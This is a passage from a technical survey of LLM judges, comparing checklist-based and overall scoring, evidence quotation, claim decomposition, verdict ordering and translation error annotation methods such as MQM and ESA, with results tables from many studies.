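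Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scores are inconsistent. The InfoBench experts' overall scores did vary, with a correlation of 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. In Huynh and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts' average overall score fell from 0.792 where all three experts had given the same score to 0.220 where all three had given different ones.

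The judge may also be at fault. A model as small as Qwen2.5-7B could answer a good question wrongly, or give the answer too much weight in its final verdict. People can also include a word limit in their criteria and forgive a reply that slightly exceeds it without being inconsistent, since they may think the limit matters less than the content. Comparing the judge's answer to each item with people's answers would help separate these explanations.

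### Comparisons that change more than the split

Tests that change several things at once have given mixed results. *Thomson* (2026) describes a split judge for answers to legal questions, which derives its criteria from each question's reference answer. Its verdicts correlated better with those of four legal experts than direct ratings did, whose correlation was only 0.35. But the split judge also received new criteria for every question, which may explain the difference.

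In *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 3D modelling, recent judges' scores on a few broad dimensions matched people's preferences better than their scores on detailed rubric items did. The average of the two did best, matching the majority preference in 83.0% of 147 pairs with GPT-5.6 Terra, 77.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76.9% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two kinds of score probably contain different errors, which partly cancel when averaged.

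*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for overall judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either scored them with detailed rubrics or picked the better of two. The lawyers' comparisons favoured the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. GPT-5.4's ranking of the three levels also agreed better with the lawyers' ranking when both made comparisons (an average rank correlation of 0.375) than when both used rubrics (0.200).

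Comparing two documents differs from scoring one in other ways besides the number of verdicts. The better documents were also usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, the results suggested that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better documents was linked to length.

*CriterAlign* (2026) shows that judges can compare texts side by side and still use separate criteria. Its judges predicted which of two pieces of code people would prefer. Scoring each piece separately and adding up the criterion scores was right 47.5% of the time. Replacing the sum with a final overall comparison raised this only to 50.3%. The full method, which compares the two pieces on each criterion, reached 66.3%. This method also removes unreliable criteria and adds guidance about people's preferences, so side-by-side comparison accounts for only part of the gain.

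### The same checklist used in different ways

The clearest test of splitting a judgment keeps both the judge and the checklist the same. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's language model for internal use, reports such a test with DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the judge. The judge chose between two replies, and experts had compared the same pairs. The table gives the judge's kappa with the experts.

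| What the judge did | Summaries | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an overall verdict without a checklist | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Read the checklist, then gave an overall verdict | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Judged each criterion, and code combined the verdicts | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Judged each criterion, then gave an overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Agreement with human ratings rose on both tasks when the judge only read the checklist. Judging each criterion raised agreement further on content generation but lowered it on summaries to below the level without a checklist. These results are averages of three runs with one judge from early 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

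The combining rule is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor result on summaries. Under this rule, a reply that fails any objective criterion loses, and the subjective criteria count only if neither reply fails an objective one. When applied to people's own verdicts on the criteria, the rule reproduced their overall choices well, with a kappa of 0.85 on summaries and 0.87 on content generation. The judge must therefore have assessed the criteria for summaries differently from the experts. The rule may have made the judge's errors worse, because a single mistaken "fail" on an objective criterion rejects a reply.

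Without the subjective criteria, the rule's kappa with people's overall choices fell to 0.72 on summaries and 0.49 on content generation. An evaluator who keeps only easily checked criteria could therefore lose much of what people care about.

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting the judgment makes judges agree with each other. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4 scored 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. In one version, the judge read a checklist and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. In the other, it answered yes or no to every item, and code calculated the share of "yes" answers. With overall scores, as few as 7 of the 16 models had the same rank under two judges. With split scores, at least 14 did, and all 16 did after the researchers removed about a third of the checklist items.

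Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the judges could agree on the wrong ranking. GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists after seeing replies from three models, including its own, so the checklists could favour replies like those. GPT-5.2 ranked first under all three judges with split scores, whereas Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with overall scores. The perfect match in ranks is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same 16 models to decide which items to remove.

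Splitting a judgment does not always make judges agree more with each other. When the 19 judges in *JudgeProfile* (2026) read each pair of replies once, they agreed on 76.7% of overall preferences and 76.5% of verdicts on 87 separate attributes. Agreement was 81.0% on 20 attributes that the researchers had selected partly because each judge answered them consistently. This suggests that which questions are asked matters more than how many.

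Splitting is therefore most promising where the judge scores each criterion much as people do and the combining rule reproduces people's overall verdicts. An evaluator can check both conditions by having people rate a sample of texts on each criterion and overall. For example, the shop's supervisors could score 100 chatbot replies this way. If the formula, applied to their criterion scores, gives results far from their overall ratings, the criteria or the formula need revising, and a better judge would not solve the problem. If the formula works with the supervisors' scores but not with the judge's, the judge is misapplying the criteria. The evaluator can then reword the criteria, add examples, or have the judge read the checklist and give an overall verdict.

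## Does the judge find the right evidence?

Structured scoring can be no better than the evidence the judge extracts. In the parcel example, the judge could make four kinds of error.

| Error | Example | What code can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The judge quotes "you can ask for a refund in the app", but the reply mentions no app | Nearly every case, by searching the reply |
| Irrelevant quotation | The judge quotes "Sorry about the delay" as a next step | A few simple cases, such as a quotation with the wrong year in it |
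| Missed passage | A longer reply explains the refund in its last sentence, and the judge overlooks it | Very little, unless the evidence has a fixed form, such as a date |
| Unnoticed absence | The reply never explains how to get the refund, and the judge doesn't notice | Whether the judge answered every item on a list of requirements, but not whether it answered correctly |

Invented quotations seem to be fairly rare, although an exact search makes them look common. *TenetBench* (2026) tests whether models follow Russian professional codes of ethics, with a judge built on Qwen3.6-27B. The judge gave a quotation from the answer as evidence for each of 1,343 violations, but an exact search found only 62.3% of the quotations. In 288 of the others, the judge had only left out formatting symbols, and in 133 it had shortened or reordered the words. The remaining 85, or 6.3% of all the quotations,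 did not occur in the answer at all. If the altered quotations count as real, five of every six rejections by the exact search were false alarms.

Code can also enforce a few rules about content. The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) ignores differences in dashes, quotation marks and spacing, then drops any quotation with fewer than two words or eight characters. When a claim compares figures for a given year, each quotation must include that year and no other. A second model then decides whether the quotations prove the whole claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) similarly has an LLM judge decide whether a clinical claim overstates its quotation or adds something that isn't in the quotation. These checks can catch irrelevant quotations, but the checking model can also make mistakes.

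Missed passages are harder to measure because someone must first mark everything the judge should have found, as researchers do with errors in translations. When the evidence is an omission from the text, there is no passage to mark, so the judge needs a list of what the text should contain.

### Splitting a text into claims

One systematic way to look for evidence is to split a text into short factual claims and check each one. The idea became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a model's answer into claims and checks them against a source of knowledge. This measures factual precision, which is different from completeness:

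$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{answer's claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{source's claims that the answer covers}}{\text{all claims in the source}}$$

Suppose a reference answer lists five cars made by Saipa, and a model's answer correctly lists two of them. Its precision is 2/2, but its completeness is 2/5. A judge that lists and checks the answer's claims will find nothing wrong.

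Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. Judges labelled each answer as fully, partly or not supported by a reference answer, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which called the judge once. With an answer list, the judge listed the answer's claims and checked each against the reference. With a reference list, it listed the reference's claims and checked whether the answer covered them. The third design used both lists. The fourth used an overall rubric that included correctness and completeness among its criteria and told the judge not to split the answer into claims.

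Zhang took 200 questions each from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; ASQA, whose questions have several readings; and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. Zhang paired each question with two answers. One was an exact copy of the reference. The other was wrong on TruthfulQA, and contained about half of the correct answers on ASQA and QAMPARI. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

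| Dataset | Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer list | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 |
| | Overall rubric | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| | Reference list | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – |
| | Both lists | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | – |
| ASQA | Answer list | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| | Overall rubric | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
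| | Reference list | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – |
| | Both lists | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | – |
| QAMPARI | Answer list | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| | Overall rubric | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| | Reference list | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – |
| | Both lists | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – |

Compared with the overall rubric, the answer list was 7 to 16 points less accurate on ASQA and the reference list was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate. Nearly all the errors were on the half answers. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of them as incomplete with the answer list, 46.5% with the overall rubric and 87% with the reference list. The reference list used 28–29% more tokens than the rubric. Using both lists took even more tokens and was less accurate than using the reference list alone, perhaps because a long list of confirmed claims makes an answer look better.

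On TruthfulQA, the answer list did slightly better than the overall rubric with all four judges, and the difference was significant with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A misconception contradicts the reference, so checking the answer's own claims can expose it. For example, according to one answer, you have to drive on the right, but according to the reference, it depends on the country. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly rated this answer unsupported when it used the answer list, but rated it partly supported when it used the overall rubric.

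The lack of an instruction to check for omissions does not fully explain the answer list's poor result on ASQA. In a smaller test on 50 answers, Zhang gave Claude Opus 4.6 an answer-list prompt that asked for completeness, and accuracy stayed at 78%. Three versions of the overall rubric reached 88% to 94%.

In another test on the same 50 answers, Zhang kept the overall rubric but asked the judge to fill in the answer list's output fields. Accuracy was 80% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% with GPT-4.1, much closer to the answer list (78% and 58%) than to the usual overall rubric (88% and 72%). The output fields may therefore account for most of the difference between the two designs, although with only 50 answers, each one changes accuracy by two percentage points.

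### Complete by whose standard?

Under the ASQA labels, an answer is incomplete if it leaves out anything in the reference, even something irrelevant to the question. For example, one question is when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The half answer gives the correct date, but it is labeled "partly supported" because the reference also includes when the amendment passed.

Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them half answers from ASQA that Zhang considered fully supported. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct under each set of labels.

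| Labels | Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Answer list | 53 | 49 | 48 |
| | Overall rubric | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| | Reference list | 59 | 56 | 55 |
| Zhang's | Answer list | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| | Overall rubric | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| | Reference list | 50 | 51 | 52 |

The order reversed with every judge. This is weak evidence that the answer list is better, because it leads the overall rubric by only one or two answers and the labels were set by one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. The reversal does show that the reference list's advantage depends on requiring answers to include everything in the reference. In another test, judges using the reference list accepted only 19% to 36% of 100 full answers written by two Claude models. Nobody had checked whether those answers were complete, so some of the rejections may be right.

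Behavioural anchors can avoid this problem if they state what a reply needs. The anchor "Names an action and how to take it" gives the judge two things to look for, so it can detect when one is missing. A model answer written by the shop might also include a greeting and a tracking link, but a reply shouldn't lose points for omitting them unless customers need them.

### Verdict first or evidence first

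All of Zhang's designs asked the judge to write its verdict before the claim lists. One version of the answer-list prompt told the judge to list the claims, check them and then decide, but its output format still began with the verdict.

The order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends only on what comes before it. If the verdict comes first, the probability of a given output is

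$$p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{text}) \times p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{text}, \text{verdict})$$

The evidence can't affect the verdict, but the verdict can affect which evidence the judge writes down. If the evidence comes first, the probability is

$$p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{text}) \times p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{text}, \text{evidence})$$

and the judge can use the evidence to decide. The difference matters less for a model that reasons before it answers, since it may already have listed the evidence in its reasoning. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. Its claim lists could not have influenced its verdicts unless it wrote them out before the requested output, so the differences between designs probably came from the instructions, which the judge read before writing anything. Writing the lists first might have made them larger or smaller.

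*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all. Two small judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers met medical and scientific criteria. Putting the verdict first was the most accurate in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a wrong critique can mislead a weak judge, which would make quoting first risky for small models.

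In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. A judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit it, so this isn't necessarily a good sign. The result is only indirect evidence about structured scoring, because the correct labels came from three stronger LLMs, not people, and a critique is not a set of quotations.

### Do quotations drive the verdict?

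A judge's explanation can leave out what changed its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges preferred responses labelled as written by a human to those labelled as written by an LLM, and responses dated 2025 to those dated 1950. The judges didn't mention the labels in their explanations, but cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. Quotations could hide a bias in the same way, since a judge can usually find a real passage to support either verdict.

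*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that the verdict and the justification influence each other. It tested diffusion language models, which can fill in any part of a text in any order. When the researchers fixed a wrong fact-checking verdict in advance, the model's justification still supported the right one in 44% of cases. In 37% it supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it contained invented facts. When the researchers fixed the justification instead, the verdict depended strongly on the justification's quality. Most LLM judges write from left to right, so these percentages may not apply to them.

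A judge that has to list evidence first may still not follow it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four judges claims with evidence on both sides, for which the correct label was "conflicting". Each judge first labelled the claims directly, then listed the evidence for and against each claim and labelled it again with that list in view. The table shows how often the judges wrongly chose one side, and how many of the one-sided verdicts in the second test contradicted evidence the judge had listed.

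| Judge | One-sided verdicts, without a list | One-sided verdicts, with a list | Went against listed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four judges, and Mistral Small 4's increase could be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 Terra also wrongly labeled 20% of one-sided claims "conflicting", up from 9%, which offset much of its gain. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 often listed the opposing evidence and ruled against it anyway.

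Some of those verdicts may be defensible, because a judge can reasonably decide that one piece of evidence outweighs another. The labels are also uncertain, since two people who reviewed 20 of the claims agreed on only 10.

In a test by Xu, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into parts and marked the evidence for each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient, and a fixed rule then chose the label from those marks. Accuracy on one-sided claims was 39%, compared with 78% for a panel of three judges that chose labels themselves. The rule did not account for which parts of a claim mattered most. A fixed formula ensures that the listed evidence affects the label, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each piece.

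Another approach is to let the judge score only from its quotations. In Tapwal, Kumar and Maple's *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries that one model had written to have the same meaning. False labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older program. After the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts. When the judges had to quote evidence, freeze it and score from it alone, they changed only 5–22%.

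Freezing the evidence also made judges declare far more ties. Ties were correct for these summaries, but the result does not show that the method would find real differences between texts. Ties alone probably don't explain the improvement. Judges that worked through the same criteria without freezing their evidence also declared many ties when the labels were hidden, but they changed 76–82% of their verdicts after the labels were revealed. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

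A judge that scores only from frozen quotations cannot recover a passage it missed, and giving it the full text as well may not solve the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked four judges whether cited documents were still in force and gave them a record of which documents had replaced others. When the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with the texts alone, usually without mentioning a problem. Telling the judges that the record was incomplete or unverified largely restored the performance of three of them, but also brought back their false alarms. An incomplete list of quotations could mislead a judge in the same way.

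In RULERS, removing the quotations and their verification lowered agreement with people only slightly, so most of the judge's accuracy there did not depend on quoting. An evaluator can test whether a score depends on a quoted passage by deleting the passage and running the judge again. If the shop's judge still chooses the middle anchor after the refund offer is deleted, and nothing else in the reply names an action, its choice did not depend on that quotation.

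## Machine translation, where error marking replaced overall scores

Machine translation researchers had people do structured scoring years before anyone tried it with an LLM. In the yearly contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), raters long gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. Those ratings were noisy and sometimes odd. In 2023, for example, professional human translations came top in only two of eight language pairs. Since 2021, WMT's contest for automatic metrics has mainly relied on annotators to mark errors and a formula to turn the marks into a score.

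### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The method is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), and Arle Lommel and colleagues introduced it in 2014. An annotator compares the translation with the original, highlights each error, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read, while a minor one is a flaw in grammar, style or word choice. The annotator gives no overall score. The usual formula adds up penalties:

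$$\text{penalty} = 5 \times \text{major} + 1 \times \text{minor} + 0.1 \times \text{punctuation}$$

Suppose a system translates the shop's reply about the late parcel into German, and the annotator marks four errors.

| Error | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" becomes "exchange" | Major | 5 |
| The apology sounds stiff | Minor | 1 |
| "Parcel" becomes a word for a small packet | Minor | 1 |
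| A comma is missing | Punctuation | 0.1 |

The total is 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, and lower is better. The highlighted words are the evidence, the severities work like behavioural anchors, and the weights are a fixed mapping. Most of the score depends on how the annotator rates the refund error. The total falls to 3.1 if the annotator calls it minor and to 2.1 if the annotator overlooks it.

Unlike a weighted average, this sum has no upper limit and grows with the length of the text. A reply twice as long with twice as many errors gets 14.2, although its error rate is the same. One mistake can also count twice. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a German translation that uses the wrong verb for "enter". That verb takes a different auxiliary from the correct one, so the annotator marked two errors.

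### Error Span Annotation brings the rating back

Kocmi and colleagues' alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the error marking but drops the error categories. The annotator highlights each error and labels it major or minor, then directly rates the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view as evidence.

Every annotator both marks errors and gives a rating, so the researchers could compare the rating with a score calculated from the same person's marks. Two groups annotated English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human translator. The table shows the Kendall correlation between each kind of score and WMT's existing MQM scores for the same passages.

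| Annotators | Errors marked per passage | Own rating | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bilingual speakers | 0.45 | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| 10 translators | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.236 |

The annotators' own ratings did better than the formula in both groups, even though taking the reference scores from an MQM formula should have favoured the formula. But all the correlations are low, and the difference in the second group is small.

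Ties may explain why the formula did worst in the group that marked fewer errors. That group marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, so at least 55% of the passages had no marked error. The formula gave all of those the same perfect score, whereas ratings can still differ between them.

A rating can also reflect an error that the annotator noticed but did not mark. To check whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the damaged words only 56% of the time, but they rated the damaged version lower 86% of the time. A separate group using MQM marked the damaged words 76% of the time, and the score calculated from their marks was worse for the damaged version 78% of the time.

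Better weights would not have helped much. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best reproduced the annotators' own ratings and found that a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one, close to the usual 5. The formula therefore seems to do worse because of what the error marks leave out.

The number of errors marked also depends heavily on the annotators. WMT's original annotators marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the new MQM group marked 0.53 in the same translations, so the average penalty was about six times as high in the original data. The two sets of scores still put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order, as did the ESA ratings. An evaluator can therefore use computed scores to rank systems, but should not compare penalties from different groups of annotators.

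ESA was also faster, typically taking 34 seconds per passage compared with 49 for MQM. The evidence on consistency is mixed, although Kocmi and colleagues conclude that ESA scores are more consistent. When annotators repeated the work two months later, their ESA scores had a higher Pearson correlation with their earlier ones than their MQM scores did (0.403 against 0.189), but a lower Kendall correlation (0.149 against 0.207).

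WMT has since largely moved to ESA. In 2025, annotators used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

### The first LLM judges of translation

In 2023, LLM judging also moved from overall scores to error marking. Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann's GEMBA prompted GPT models for a score from 0 to 100, and their GEMBA-MQM then prompted GPT-4 to list errors in the style of MQM. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues at Google, 2023) presented a similar method, AutoMQM, and compared it with direct rating, using GEMBA's prompt for the ratings.

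The judges were two sizes of PaLM-2, the smaller Bison and the larger Unicorn, tested with and without a human reference translation. The table shows results first with direct rating and then with AutoMQM. The middle columns give the Pearson correlation with human MQM scores, and the last column gives the share of system pairs that the judge ranked correctly.

| Judge | English to German | Chinese to English | Pairs of systems |
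|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorn, with reference | 0.401 → 0.432 | 0.349 → 0.442 | 86.4% → 87.6% |
| Unicorn, without | 0.275 → 0.368 | 0.252 → 0.429 | 80.5% → 83.4% |
| Bison, with reference | 0.394 → 0.369 | 0.322 → 0.355 | 86.4% → 84.0% |
| Bison, without | 0.355 → 0.297 | 0.299 → 0.331 | 84.0% → 87.6% |

AutoMQM improved every result for Unicorn, but results for Bison were mixed, so the method seems to need a capable judge.

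The comparison favours AutoMQM somewhat, because its prompts contained the example annotations that had worked best, while direct rating had no examples. But examples almost never improved direct rating, because the models copied the numbers in them. Bison never gave a score of 79 without examples, yet after seeing one example with that score, it gave 79 more often than any other score. Without examples, the models mostly chose from a few familiar scores, such as 90 and 95. AutoMQM's scores were much more varied.

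The judges also marked too much text. They found over half of the words in major errors, but Unicorn's marks averaged about five words, compared with about two for people. On single passages, neither method matched the correlations of 0.549 and 0.581 reached by MetricX-XXL, one of the best specialised metrics of the time, which was trained on human scores. But MetricX-XXL ordered only 81.1% of system pairs correctly, less than Unicorn did with either method when it had a reference translation.

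### Apple's study of marks by people and models

Newer models still marked errors less reliably than people in most of the tests in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, Apple, October 2026). The study tested four models as judges with no examples in the prompt, and the three open-weight models used little or no reasoning. One of its datasets was WMT's 2023 MQM data for English to German and Chinese to English, in which three people had annotated every passage.

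The table shows agreement on error spans as F1, which is high only if one annotator marks most of the errors that another marked and few additional ones. In the first row, two marks match if they share at least one character. In the other rows, they must also have the same severity or category.

| Type of error | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
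| Any | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On major errors, three of the four models came close to human agreement, but on minor errors their agreement was about half the human level or less. The effect on the final score depends on how good the translations are. In WMT's English-to-German data, 67% of the marked errors were minor, but they account for only about 29% of the total penalty because a minor error has a weight of 1 and a major error a weight of 5. When two good translations contain no major errors, their ranking depends on the minor ones, and this happens more often as translation systems improve.

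People also find it hard to tell whether a passage has any errors. Their F1 on identifying error-free passages was only 0.10, and the best model's was 0.15. The 2026 contest added a task in which systems only have to detect error-free passages (WMT, 2026).

The models quoted each error and gave its start and end positions in the text, but at least 80% of each model's positions did not match the quotation. Almaghout and colleagues therefore used code to search for the quoted words and took the first match as the error's position.

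That repair can fail when the quoted words occur more than once. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) found in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that 21% of the error spans in one English-to-German dataset were not unique, often because they were punctuation marks or short common words. They trained their error-marking model, GemSpanEval, to add neighbouring words to such a quotation until it occurs only once. An evaluator who needs positions should therefore ask the judge for a unique quotation and use code to locate it.

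The judges' most serious failure was with translations in the wrong language variety. In the WMT25 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators gave these a zero, as instructed, and agreed almost perfectly (alpha above 0.90). The LLM judges had the same instruction but gave the translations high scores, so their agreement with people was worse than chance. The judges rated these translations directly, but a score computed from marked errors would also have been too high if the judge had not marked the wrong variety as an error. Code that detects the language variety could catch such cases before the judge reads them.

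### Yandex's study of finding errors and ranking translations

Also in October 2026, Yandex researchers reported better results with stronger models. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations. Three professional linguists annotated every translation, marking errors on a five-level severity scale and rating Accuracy and Fluency separately. Code converted the severities to MQM's major and minor errors and computed a score.

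The researchers' best system had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each annotate the translation, then had Claude Opus 4.6 merge the three reports. The table compares this system with each model alone, and with one expert measured against the other two. The last three columns show how often each chose the same translation from a pair as the experts did.

| Annotator | Error spans (F1) | Computed MQM score | Accuracy rating | Fluency rating |
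|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 45.5 | 75.3% | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Combined system | 52.1 | 69.3% | 67.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 67.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 65.7% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 74.7% | 67.1% | 68.5% |

The combined system matched the experts' error marks better than another expert did, mainly because it found more of them (60.3% against 46.8%). Annotating 10,000 translations once would cost about $1,720 with the system and $48,920 with an expert. But the system's computed scores ranked translations less well than the expert's did. Chance could account for part of that six-point gap, because with 300 pairs each percentage has a standard error of up to about 2.7 points.

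Gemini 3.1 Pro found fewer errors than the combined system but ranked translations almost as well as the expert. The formula may explain this, because if a judge marks a doubtful error in one translation and overlooks an equally doubtful one in the other, the difference in penalties can reverse the ranking. When ranking two translations, treating both alike is therefore more important than finding every error.

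Another test by Popov and colleagues fits this explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash annotated both translations of a passage in one call, it found fewer of the experts' errors (32.5%, down from 38.9%), but its computed scores were higher for the better translation more often (73.3% of the time, up from 68.0%). The gain was only 1.3 points for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve.

### Why the results differ so much

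Almaghout and colleagues report that the best automatic systems at WMT25 reached an F1 of only 9–13% on error spans, compared with 47% for a second human annotator. This seems to contradict the Yandex results, but Popov and colleagues also ran their combined system on WMT data and got very different results.

| Translations | Human marks | Second person, F1 | Combined system, F1 | Errors found | Marks that match |
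|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | Yandex experts | 45.5 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| English to German | WMT23, MQM | 35.7 | 39.7 | 45.2 | 35.5 |
| Chinese to English | WMT23, MQM | 42.9 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 48.4 |
| Czech to German | WMT25, ESA | 27.2 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 22.9 |
| English to Italian | WMT25, ESA | 22.6 | 18.2 | 70.1 | 10.5 |
| English to Chinese | WMT25, ESA | 16.7 | 16.1 | 64.5 | 9.2 |

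On the last two datasets, the system found most of the errors that people had marked, but about nine in ten of its marks matched no human mark. Some of these were probably real errors that the annotators had missed. Yandex's experts typically spent 14 minutes on a passage, while WMT25's English-to-Russian annotators spent about 68 seconds, and the WMT annotators marked only 12.3% of the errors that the experts marked. A thorough judge gets a low F1 when annotators miss many errors, so F1 alone cannot show whether the judge or the annotators were wrong.

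Results also depend on the prompt. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GEMBA-MQM's prompt gave an F1 of 27.0, and a short prompt with two carefully chosen examples gave 45.7. The best examples had annotations that experts had agreed on, while examples from WMT25's annotators lowered F1 from 39.3 to 37.0. Almaghout and colleagues found no benefit from examples, perhaps because theirs were less suitable.

How closely an LLM's error marks match those of professionals depends on the model. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs the same prompt and compared their marks with those of professionals on 225 translated test questions. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55, Mistral-Large 0.23, GPT-4o-mini 0.15 and LLaMA-4 0.13. Only one person annotated each language, so the study cannot show how close GPT-5.2 came to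 the level of agreement between human annotators.

The rule for matching error marks can change the result as much as the prompt can. Popov and colleagues scored the same marks from Claude Opus 4.6 under three matching rules. F1 was 47.3 when any overlap counted as a match, 36.8 when partial overlaps earned only partial credit, and 54.1 when GPT-5.4 decided whether two marks described the same error.

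WMT25 counted matching characters, so long marks had more influence than short ones. People sometimes marked a whole passage as wrong, especially in languages that translation systems handle badly. Missing such a passage lowers a judge's score far more than missing a wrong word, which may explain part of the gap between 9–13% and 47%. In Almaghout and colleagues' own tests on WMT25 data, the models reached about two thirds of human agreement when any overlap counted as a match (0.30 to 0.31, against 0.45), but only about 40% when agreement was measured by matching characters (0.16 to 0.18, against 0.43).

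### Computed against direct scores

Direct rating by LLMs did well at WMT25 when the goal was to rank translation systems. Lavie and colleagues asked 12 general-purpose LLMs to score translations without examples or extra training. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on a measure of agreement with people about which system is better. This was the highest result of any method on the language pairs with reference translations. Random errors in single ratings largely average out when whole systems are compared.

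On individual passages, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, lower than chrF (0.554), a simple program that counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they note that the passages were unusually long and difficult.

Juraska and colleagues' MetricX-25 also outputs a score directly, but it was trained on past human scores. It reached 0.530 on passages and 0.711 on systems. The system result may be weak partly because developers tune translation systems to do well on popular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, MetricX-25's result rose to 0.756, while GPT-4.1's changed little, to 0.840. A metric trained on human scores can therefore lose accuracy once developers optimise for it, just as a fixed formula can.

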